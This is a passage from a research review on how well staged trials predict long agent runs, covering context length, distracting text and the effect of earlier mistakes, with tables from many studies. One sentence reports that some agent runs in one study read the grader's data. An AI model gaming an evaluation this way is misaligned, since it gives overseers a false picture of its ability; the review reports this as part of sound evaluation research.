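Linked problems differ from an agent's stages in ways that could make the gap larger. The model usually gets no tool results that might reveal a mistake, and it has to fit every solution into one response of limited length. Some responses ended before the model answered all the problems. A low score on a long chain may therefore reflect poor use of the limited space as well as confusion caused by earlier text.

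*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates could be higher when earlier text was in context. The study paired unrelated mathematics problems and varied what four DeepSeek models saw before attempting the second. Success on the second problem was 36.2% with nothing from the first, 57.2% with the first answer, and 58.3% with the first answer and its reasoning.

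The prompts behind this apparently large benefit from history also contained different instructions, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct. The first answer had no mathematical bearing on the second problem, so it may have helped by showing the model what form an answer should take. As Liu and colleagues note, the result compares whole prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

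A harness can also be designed so that the trials match the full run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The system gives the model each move as a separate, short problem, and the researchers test a random sample of moves to predict the success of a full run. The model starts each move with a short context in the full run too, so the trials don't leave out a long history. The error rate per move remained stable as the number of disks increased. Most of the tasks in this report can't be divided so neatly, because the agent has to discover the later steps.

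### Products without full runs, and full runs without stage trials

Some studies report a chained estimate without a full-run success rate to compare it with. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use more powerful permissions than a request requires. In one test, a model had to choose the narrowest suitable skill, a written set of instructions and limits for a type of task. In a separate test with different requests, it received the correct skill and had to choose tools within those limits. Multiplying the two success rates gave between 6.4% and 14.3% for the ten models.

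Li and colleagues call this product "an optimistic upper bound", because it assumes the stages are independent and ignores the effects of choosing the wrong skill. But a product of averages isn't an upper bound if the same requests tend to be easy at both stages.

In their own results, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to choose a suitable skill for 3.3% of plain requests and 77.3% of requests that seemed to call for a broader scope. When choosing tools, it failed on 23.8% of plain requests and 82.2% of those near the limits of the skill. If half of all requests were plain at both stages and half were difficult at both, the model would avoid failure at both stages on 39% of requests, but multiplying its average rates would give an estimate of only 28%. There were no full runs to show whether the chained estimate was actually too low.

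In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded checkpoints during full runs of simulated security tasks but ran no separate stage trials. In their main task, an agent had to find a piece of information, complete some intermediate steps, and then use what it had found. They reported how often runs that found the information went on to complete the task, which is the kind of rate a stage trial is meant to predict. The rate was 97.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 36.1% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

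The study also shows that a short piece of text can change how often a stage succeeds. Shao and colleagues added either a hint about the environment or a neutral message of the same length early in the run. With the hint, the share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information rose from 65.5% to 95.4%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered it from 98.9% to 79.1%. Someone also has to write a short description to start a fresh-context stage trial, and its wording could shift the measured success rate as much as the missing history does.

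## Does a longer context by itself lower an agent's success?

Adding text to a model's context can lower its success even when the text is blank. The clearest evidence comes from tests of now-old models on short questions. The effect of length is harder to isolate in agents, because runs that produce more text usually also involve more data and more chances to make a mistake. Recent models and harnesses handle long tasks much better than those of 2025, but success still tends to fall as the amount of text grows.

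### Tokens, distractions and steps

By the time an agent starts writing the report in stage 4 of the air-pollution task, its context might hold 150,000 tokens. Much of this text no longer matters, such as descriptions of datasets the agent rejected and error messages from scripts it has since fixed. The agent may also have taken a hundred steps, each with some chance of a mistake.

Context length, distracting material and the number of steps all grow during a run, but they could lower success for different reasons. In a longer context, the model has to pick out the few relevant tokens from a larger number. Distracting material can lead it to use the wrong ones, such as a temperature column from a rejected dataset that used different units. More steps give the model more chances to make an error, even when the context is short.

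A fresh context removes the old text, so stage trials leave out any harm from length and distraction. They don't leave out the steps. The agent takes the steps of the current stage in either case, and the chained estimate already includes its chance of failing the earlier ones. If long tasks were hard only because they have many steps, the context effect would be 1. (Undetected errors that earlier steps left in the files would still matter, but through the start-state effect.)

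### How attention spreads over a long input

A language model combines information from different parts of its context through a calculation called attention. For each token it processes, it gives every earlier token a score, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model writes next. Because the total is fixed, each token added to the context, even a blank one, reduces the weight left for the others.

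Suppose that one token holds the fact the model needs, and that its score is 7 points higher than the score of every other token. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so among n other tokens the right one receives

weight = e⁷ / (e⁷ + n)

The token's weight is 52% with 1,000 other tokens and 1.1% with 100,000. For the token to keep the same weight in the longer context, its lead would have to rise from 7 to 11.6.

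A distractor can hurt performance in a context of any length. If it gets the same attention score as the right token, it receives the same attention weight.

Real models repeat this calculation many times, and training can teach them to score the right token far above the rest. The example shows why length could matter, but not how much accuracy a model loses.

### From finding facts to using them

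Early research mostly tested whether a model could find a fact in a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) reported that models used information in the middle of a long input less effectively than information at either end. *RULER* (2024) and *NoLiMa* (2025) added harder tests, such as combining several facts or finding a passage that shares few words with the question. According to Mittal's summary in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), these studies generally found that models can effectively use much less text than their advertised context windows hold. In July 2025, the software company Chroma published *Context Rot*, a report on how performance declines as inputs get longer, and many researchers now use that name for the decline.

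A model that fails a long-context test might have missed the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the problem and the question, and separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

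In one example, a model received x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then 25,000 spaces and a question about x2 + 46. It wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues used three kinds of filler: essays, spaces, and masked tokens. The model gives masked tokens no attention, so they only increase the distance between the problem and the question. Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost accuracy on school mathematics problems with all three kinds of filler.

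| Filler | Amount (tokens) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 26,250 | 35 |
| Spaces | 30,000 | 30 |
| Masked tokens | 30,000 | 15 |

With masked tokens, the model attended to exactly the same text as in the short version, so distraction or thinly spread attention can't explain the loss. Du and colleagues link it to a bias in training, which gives models more practice with some positions than others. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% when they put the spaces before the problem and the question directly after it, so the distance between problem and question isn't the whole explanation either.

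The order in the table doesn't hold for every task. On programming problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked tokens but only 19 with spaces. The larger commercial models of the time also lost much less. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points with spaces, and Gemini 2.0 did slightly better on the mathematics problems with spaces than without. (The results include a loss of 67.6 points for Claude on multiple-choice questions, but they also list identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, so at least some of its figures may be wrong.)

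Du and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having Mistral recite the problem, then solve it in a new context containing only the recited text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. A stage trial with a fresh context helps an agent in the same way, as long as the short description includes everything the agent needs.

### Agents with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents in long contexts on 15 types of office task, such as compiling a final exam schedule from course announcements and emails. For each type, the instructions stay the same, but the amount of data the agent's tools would return varies from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 tasks at each length. The agents worked in a simple harness in which the context keeps growing.

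| Data to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| 16K | 84.0% | 70.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% |
| 32K | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| 64K | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| 96K | 45.3% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| 128K | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| 256K | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |

These declines are too large to attribute to length alone, because the longer versions also require more work. Suppose an agent has to enter 10 exams in the shortest version and 320 in the longest, and makes a mistake on 0.5% of them. Its chance of a perfect schedule would fall from 95% to 20% even if context length had no effect.

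The harness also deleted the oldest text when a run outgrew the model's context window. At the 128K setting, Claude Opus 4.5's runs came to about 433,000 tokens, more than twice the size of its window, so the agent had to repeat tool calls to recover the deleted information.

Some of the failures look like effects of a long context. In one task, an agent fetched the first 100 products in a store that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria, and stopped as if it had seen them all. In another, an agent read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Above 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls, although there was more data to read.

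Newer models score much higher. In results collected in *Context as an Environment* (2026), MiniMax M3 solved 49.3% of the tasks at 256K in a simple harness, compared with the 5.3% Zeng and colleagues had measured for the earlier MiniMax M2.1. Qwen3.8-Max solved 89.3% at 128K and 86.7% at 256K, a difference of only two tasks. But it used a special harness that manages the context through programs, and there is no result for it in a simple harness, so we can't tell how much the model itself contributed to keeping the two scores close.

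In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the complete history in context. Across all seven lengths, Kimi-K3 solved 69.7% of the tasks, GLM-5.3 62.9% and Qwen3.7-Plus 43.6%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table average 60.5%. The other three models are newer, but their success still generally declined with length.

Comparing harnesses on identical tasks gives better evidence about the context itself, since the amount of data stays the same. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) showed Gemini 3 Flash the size and age of each block of text in its context and let it move blocks into files, where it could still read them. The model solved 38 of 75 LOCA-bench tasks this way, compared with 17 in a simple harness.

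Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 15 LOCA-bench tasks in a row in a single session, so most tasks began with the records of several unrelated ones. In a harness that let the context grow to about 900,000 tokens before summarizing it, the agent solved 54 of 75 tasks. When the same harness moved old text into searchable records, typically cutting the context from 242,000 to 64,000 tokens, the agent solved 66. With the shorter context, it solved 14 tasks that it had failed with the longer one and failed only two that it had solved, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

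Both comparisons suggest that agents do better with less text in context, as long as they can retrieve what they need. But the improved harnesses also gave the agents new tools, such as ones for searching old results or running code on them, which could have helped at any context length. A scan flagged 11 runs of the 54-task version and 8 of the other for reading the grader's data, and Ruan and colleagues left these runs in the totals. They didn't also run each task in a new session, which would have shown how much the accumulated history lowered success in total.

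### Relevant and irrelevant additions

In the filler experiments, irrelevant essays did more harm than spaces. Llama's score on a simple addition task fell 59 points with about 7,000 tokens of essays and 48 points with 30,000 spaces. But an agent's history is rarely so clearly irrelevant, and text that helps with one part of the work may interfere with another.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested whether a longer context by itself lowers success, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answered without writing out its reasoning first. The model kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step, it received a record and had to give it the next number, copy its code, and add two figures. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate. In some runs, Serval inserted a block of text before every record but left the blocks out of the history so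 that they didn't accumulate.

| Text inserted before each record | Prompt length at step 100 | Runs with a numbering error | Error rate for copying and adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,861 tokens | 0 of 20 | 0.77% |
| List of codes already seen | 6,250 tokens | 20 of 20 | 0.57% |
| Irrelevant prose and made-up codes | 6,668 tokens | 20 of 20 | 0.58% |

Without insertions, the model numbered all 8,000 records correctly. Inserting either block made it lose count in every run, although the blocks lengthened the prompt by only 7% to 14%. Copying and adding hardly changed. The list of codes cut errors in recognizing duplicates by about three quarters, as intended.

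With the relevant list, the model typically made its first numbering error at step 18, compared with step 114 with the irrelevant block. The two blocks also differed in length and layout, so Serval ran another test with a list that looked just like the relevant one but contained only made-up codes that weren't in the ledger. The model lost count in 19 of 20 runs with each list. The result was too imprecise to show whether relevance made a difference, because the error rate with the made-up codes could have been anywhere from one-third to two and a half times the rate with the real ones.

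The content of the added text did matter in a further experiment of 200 steps. With the irrelevant block alone, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. When a short, exact reminder of the last number followed the block, it never lost count. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder didn't help, and 19 of 20 runs had errors.

The experiment tested one small model on an artificial task, so its error rates won't carry over to a current agent. But it is a reason not to treat the harm from added text as a single number. The same inserted text might hurt an agent when it has to track how many files it has processed, but make no difference when it writes a function.

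### Search agents that stop too early

Longer contexts can also affect when an agent stops. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models that searched for answers to difficult questions. In longer runs, the agents more often gave up or submitted a wrong answer they had described as uncertain. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of its attempts.

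Hard questions take longer to research, so some of these failures would have happened regardless of context. To test the effect of the history more directly, Xia and colleagues deleted parts of it during the runs, always keeping the three latest turns. The following figures are for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp.

| Deleted from the history | Average length of context | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
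| Nothing | 57,800 tokens | 22.3 |
| Old tool results | 20,700 tokens | 40.5 |
| Old reasoning | 71,700 tokens | 27.6 |

Across the tests, deleting either the old results or the old reasoning reduced the combined rate at which agents gave up or gave wrong answers they were unsure of. Yet the agents took more turns in both cases, and they also accumulated more text when their old reasoning was deleted. The number of tokens or turns alone therefore can't explain why agents stopped early. Runs that stopped early contained more repeated failures, and a record of failed attempts may itself make a model more likely to quit.

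Keeping only the latest three turns almost eliminated these endings, but many more runs finished without any answer. The agents had lost their record of what they had searched.

### Mittal's test of steps against length

In a study of 10,664 runs with nine models, Mittal tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. Six were open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

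Mittal used four artificial tasks. In three of them, the model received a series of operations and had to report the result of updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, or editing a string of letters. In the fourth, an agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, and could see each link only after reaching the one before it. The tasks had between 2 and 32 steps, although Mittal ran out of funds before testing the hidden chain beyond 16.

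On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, fell from 100% at four steps to 67% at eight and 27% at 16. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

For the other three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations.

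| Name | What the model received | Slope | Odds of success after each doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 times as high |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a record of the current state and only recent history | −0.69 | 0.50 times as high |
| Padded | All operations in a single turn | −0.40 | 0.67 times as high |

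The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds when the number of steps doubles, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At these slopes, a model that succeeded 80% of the time with two steps would succeed 41% of the time with 32 steps in the natural version and 20% of the time in the compressed one. The difference between these two slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The padded slope was statistically indistinguishable from the natural one, but success started lower in the padded version, and the natural version had the highest success rate at every number of steps.

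Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. Mittal reasons that shortening the context should have helped if length were the cause, but it made the decline steeper.

However, the compressed version removed information as well as length. Mittal notes that it deleted the model's own earlier reasoning. The result shows that losing this reasoning outweighed any benefit of a shorter context, but that benefit could still have been real. The padded version doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Despite its name, it contains no padding, and its text still gets longer as operations are added. Mittal would have needed to add filler while keeping the number of operations fixed, as Du and colleagues did.

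The contexts were probably also too short to test the effect of length well. Thirty-two brief operations and their answers might fill a few thousand tokens, compared with the hundreds of thousands in LOCA-bench. The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their rates of decline are weak evidence about current agents.

Mittal also reports that agents get worse within a run. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But this is what we should expect even if the risk of a new mistake never changes. Once an account balance is wrong, later balances will be wrong too, and Mittal found that models rarely recovered from an error. If a model had a constant 5% chance of its first error at each step and never recovered, 90% of runs would be correct at step 2 and only 46% at step 15. To show a growing risk, we would need the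 error rate among runs that had made no mistake so far. (Whether seeing an earlier mistake makes a new one more likely is a separate question.)

The study's projections for longer tasks don't match its own formula. Mittal gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and says that task success equals this rate raised to the power of the number of steps. That gives about 2% for a task with eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%. The projection for 100 steps is 24%. No single rate gives both projections, because 42% at eight steps requires a rate of 0.90 per step and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

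Mittal may have calculated a projection for each model and task and then averaged them. If one model succeeds at 22% of steps and another at 100%, their average success rate per step is 61%, but their average chance of completing all eight steps is 50%. Either way, an evaluator can't use the published projections to predict how a particular agent will do.

### What to expect at later stages

If the carried text doesn't help the agent, the context effect should be below 1 and fall further as the context grows. An evaluator who checked only stage 2 might find almost no effect, even if the effect at the last stages made the chained estimate much too high.

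The harness can limit this growth. If it cuts the context back to 60,000 tokens whenever the context reaches 240,000, the context at stage 10 needn't be longer than at stage 4. The number of earlier stages would then be a poor guide to the harm, and the evaluator would need to know how much text the model receives when each stage begins.

None of these studies gives the size of the context effect for a current agent. The decline on LOCA-bench is too steep to use as an estimate because it includes the extra work of processing more data. For some tasks, the effect may even go in the opposite direction. In Mittal's compressed version, models did worse with less history, which would correspond to a context effect above 1 if a fresh context left out the same information.

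Question-answering tests are especially likely to miss the benefits of keeping earlier text, because the researchers write filler that is unrelated to the problem and the model loses nothing useful when it is removed. In the air-pollution task, by contrast, the old text might contain the agent's only explanation of why it converted one station's readings to different units.

An error also has different consequences in an agent run than in a question-answering test. In the test, a model that misremembers a number gives a wrong answer and the test ends. An agent can often correct the error by opening the file again, which takes only a turn. But it may also write the wrong number into the file, where it will remain after the harness has cleared the context.

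## Do an agent's earlier mistakes cause later ones?

A language model that answers without reasoning first is more likely to make a mistake when its context already contains mistakes. Some models trained to reason don't repeat their earlier arithmetic mistakes, but a wrong attempt at a whole problem can still make them less likely to succeed. In the tests described below, the strongest models' success rates fell by only a few percentage points. None of these tests measured how mistakes in one stage of a current agent's run affect the next stage.

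Stage trials with fresh contexts leave out any such harm, which pushes the chained estimate towards an overestimate.

### A running sum with a rewritten history

Mittal's study couldn't separate new mistakes from the lasting effects of old ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing how they scored each step. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported only the new total.

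A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the model has reported 40 when the total should be 50, and the next word is worth 7. An answer of 47 counts as correct because it contains no new mistake.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but their accuracy per turn fell over the conversation. To test whether length or earlier mistakes caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote a model's past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any decline from the first turn with an error-free history had to come from length, and any further decline as they added errors had to come from the errors, an effect they named self-conditioning.

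They found both kinds of decline. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But size didn't prevent self-conditioning in larger models, and their accuracy kept falling as the share of errors in the history rose.

This may be because models first learn by predicting how a text continues, and a transcript full of bad arithmetic probably continues with more bad arithmetic. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples. Larger models follow such patterns better, which may be why they also show the effect.

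Self-conditioning can't begin until the model makes a mistake. In Serval's ledger experiment, described earlier, the model kept a perfect count when nothing interrupted it. Serval attributes the difference from the running sum to the difficulty of each step, since adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits.

### What changes when a model reasons first

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

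They suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern. The harness also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so the model thought about each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. (The earlier words were still in the context, so a model could add everything up again.)

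When Gemma 3 models reasoned step by step only because they were prompted to, they still got worse as their histories contained more errors. Telling the models to check the previous total didn't solve the problem either. Gemma 3 improved at first but filled its context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

An agent can't always recalculate from the original inputs. If it overwrote the raw air-pollution file while cleaning the data, it has only its own table to work from in stage 3.

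### Why a shorter history helped here

Sinha and colleagues also tested a sliding window that kept only the latest few turns in Gemma 3 12B's context. The model stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter. In Mittal's study, by contrast, models did worse with a compressed history.

The difference probably comes from what the deleted text contained. In the running sum, the next answer depends only on the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. Older turns contain outdated totals, some of them wrong, so deleting those turns removes nothing the model needs. Mittal's compressed version, however, removed earlier reasoning that the models seem to have needed.

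*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a longer test that also shows how well a model can do given a complete and correct state. Three older models tracked things such as budgets and warehouse stock through 100-turn conversations. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a separate program supplied the exact current state at every turn, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher than with the full history.

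Neither experiment isolates the harm from old mistakes. The sliding window removed errors but also shortened the context, and Şenol's summary also corrected the state. An agent that writes its own summary might copy a wrong total into it.

### Wrong attempts at the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models could disregard a failed attempt. They gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzle-solving, along with one or two wrong solutions written by open models. They told the models to check each one before writing their own solution. The researchers chose problems that strong open models solved on some attempts but not others.

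The following figures average the results from four sets of competition mathematics, which contained 60 of these problems in total.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One draft marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
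| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 18.9% |

When given wrong drafts, open models typically lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics, and some lost much more on other tasks. For example, Qwen3-32B's success on a number puzzle fell from 78% to 25% with two wrong drafts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only 2 or 3 points on average with one wrong draft, but they already solved most of the problems, so the problems didn't test the limit of their ability.

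The last column shows results when the prompt included repeated warnings that the draft's answer was wrong and an instruction not to copy it. This helped Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B, though both still did worse than with no draft. GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with the warnings than without them. But on a set of general-knowledge questions, five of six models did better with a draft marked as wrong than with no draft, perhaps because it ruled out one of the multiple-choice answers.

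Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a number puzzle, to see what the models copied from wrong drafts. A player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A draft that begins with 8 × 3 cannot reach 24 using the remaining 3 and 8. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. When the models had seen a wrong draft, their new solutions were closer to it than the solutions they wrote without seeing it. The researchers call this pull towards similar errors contextual drag.

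Part of the measured loss came from the instructions. On one mathematics contest, GPT-OSS-20B solved 59% of problems without a draft and 42% with a wrong one. When the prompt also told it to check the draft step by step, it solved 21%. Nemotron-32B, however, did better on science questions when it had to check the draft.

Recognizing that a draft was wrong didn't always stop it from hurting a model's performance. Cheng and colleagues separately analyzed attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On the same contest, Nemotron-32B solved 86% of problems in these attempts, compared with 80% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 34%, compared with 57% without one. Looking only at these attempts favors the with-draft scores, because a model that can find the mistake is more likely to be able to solve the problem.

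Earlier mistakes also matter when a model revises its own work. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate over repeated revisions, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts made it more accurate. Additional training reduced the harm from wrong drafts but also made the model benefit less from correct ones.

### Slips and wrong approaches

Sinha and colleagues found no harm from past errors in the running sum, while Cheng and colleagues found that one wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on mathematics problems by 16 points. Both groups tested Qwen3 models that reasoned, but the errors were of different kinds, which may explain the different results. In the running sum, the method is clear, and the only errors in the history are wrong numbers. In a competition problem, the model has to choose a method, and the draft suggests a bad one.

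The prompts differed too. Cheng and colleagues required the model to examine the draft and allowed it to reuse sound ideas, while the models in the running-sum task could ignore their old totals.

If an agent mistypes the factor for converting one pollution reading, checking the calculation will probably reveal the error. But if it decides to replace missing readings with zeros, the data can remain misleading even if every later calculation is correct. When the predictions turn out badly in stage 3, the agent might try several kinds of model without reconsidering the zeros.

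*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are deeper and harder for them to correct. If this is right, it is a reason to worry more about wrong approaches than about slips as models improve. The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are some evidence against the hypothesis, since they suggest that stronger models are also better at abandoning a bad draft.

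A model's accuracy on problems when its context has no errors may be a poor guide to which problems will become difficult once errors are present. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems before and after adding two wrong answers to their earlier turns. The correlation across problems was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, but 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator therefore couldn't safely account for earlier errors by lowering the accuracy on every task by the same percentage.

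### Conversations that don't recover

Models can also build on a guess they made before they had enough information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. The models often answered too early and kept relying on their wrong answers after new information arrived. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

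Repeating all the information at the end recovered only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message, 59.1% when they arrived over several turns, and 76.6% when a final message repeated them all. In the last case, the model had everything it needed in one message, so the remaining loss of about 14 points came from having the earlier conversation in context. That conversation included premature answers and also made the context longer, and either could have contributed to the loss.

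The problem remains in newer models. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that spreading the instructions over several turns lowered scores by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 to 22 for three other models. They then reran the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." If those replies were the main cause, this should have recovered most of the loss, but it raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0% to 57.7%.

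The small average combined large gains and large losses. Removing the replies improved scores by 22 points on tasks that required tool calls but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 15 points. Replacing the replies with neutral text of the same length produced almost the same results as the short version, so the replies' content mattered independently of their length.

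Şenol found a much larger benefit in mathematics from leaving out the model's replies. On 48 tasks, the success rate rose from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral 7B. With its own replies in context, Mistral often kept asking for information after it had received everything. These models are small or old, and newer results from Li and colleagues suggest that leaving out replies would not help every model or task.

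Researchers also disagree about why the conversations fail. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. If they are right, the loss should be smaller for an agent that receives complete instructions at the start. It could still occur when the agent has to discover important facts, such as a dataset's units, as it works.

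### Mistakes in agent runs

In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs. They judged that repeated or worsening mistakes resembled it in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on the household tasks in ALFWorld and 33% on the shopping tasks in WebShop. These patterns can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones. An agent that doesn't understand a shop's search page might repeat the same bad search even if it couldn't see its first attempt.

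An agent can repeat a mistake because the mistake is still in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents with small models that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and links this to language models' tendency to copy text. Clearing the context removes the failed call, but it also removes the information about why the call failed.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in working environments. In one task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by using tools to find the right entries. In an initial set of 1,350 runs, agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those, or 37%, the grid contained a wrong entry that a tool had confirmed as saved. The tool confirmed only that it had stored the entry.

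The researchers restored 319 unfinished grids that each contained a wrong entry and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. They changed the history but left the error in the grid, then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or incorrect entries were correct at the end.

| History given to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50.1% |
| Original history and a neutral note | 50.6% |
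| Original history and a note giving the error and its correction | 65.8% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct entry | 43.7% |

Removing the visible mistake made the models do worse, because the mistake was still in the grid and the history now made it look as if there was nothing to fix. But almost two-thirds of the loss came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no established explanation for that part. Most runs also used up their limit of 24 steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

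In a separate test with everyday apps, task success was 28% when a message falsely reported that a database change had succeeded, compared with 45% when the message correctly reported that it had failed. These models used the history to decide what was left to do, so a false record could lead them to skip necessary work.

These tests don't measure self-conditioning, because that would require the environment to be correct in both conditions and past mistakes to be visible in only one. They show that a current agent can finish with an undetected mistake, and that hiding the record of a mistake doesn't repair the mistake itself.

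### Which mistakes reach the next stage

If any mistake fails the task, self-conditioning can't lower the success rate, because the run has already failed before the first mistake can cause another. Self-conditioning matters when the agent can repair a mistake or when the milestone check doesn't detect one.

Suppose stage 3 requires 20 correct steps, and the agent has a 2% chance of a mistake at each one. Its chance of passing is 67% (0.98²⁰). If a repaired mistake from stage 2 is still visible in the context and raises the risk to 6% per step, the chance of passing falls to 29%. If half of the runs that reach stage 3 have such a mistake in their context, the average success rate across all runs that reach it is 48%, and the context effect is about 0.72. The increase to 6% is invented, and the results for reasoning models suggest that a simple slip could have a much smaller effect.

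In the air-pollution task, the check at the end of stage 2 for consistent units and no duplicate days would treat the following mistakes differently.

| Mistake while cleaning the data | Result of the check | What remains in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistypes a column name, sees an error message and fixes it | Pass | A record of the slip in the context |
| The agent leaves readings in two different units | Fail | Nothing, because the run ends |
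| The agent replaces missing readings with zeros | Pass | The misleading table and the reasons for making it |
| The agent misremembers where a station is but doesn't use the location | Pass | A false statement in the context |

If the harness let the agent retry after a failed check, the agent would repair the mixed-units mistake, and the record of both attempts would carry over into stage 3. An evaluator who counts only first attempts would exclude that run.

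A fresh context wouldn't remove the zeros, because they are in the table. Keeping the history might make the problem worse by making the zeros look like a settled decision, or it might help the agent trace the mistake and undo it.

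## When does the accumulated history help?

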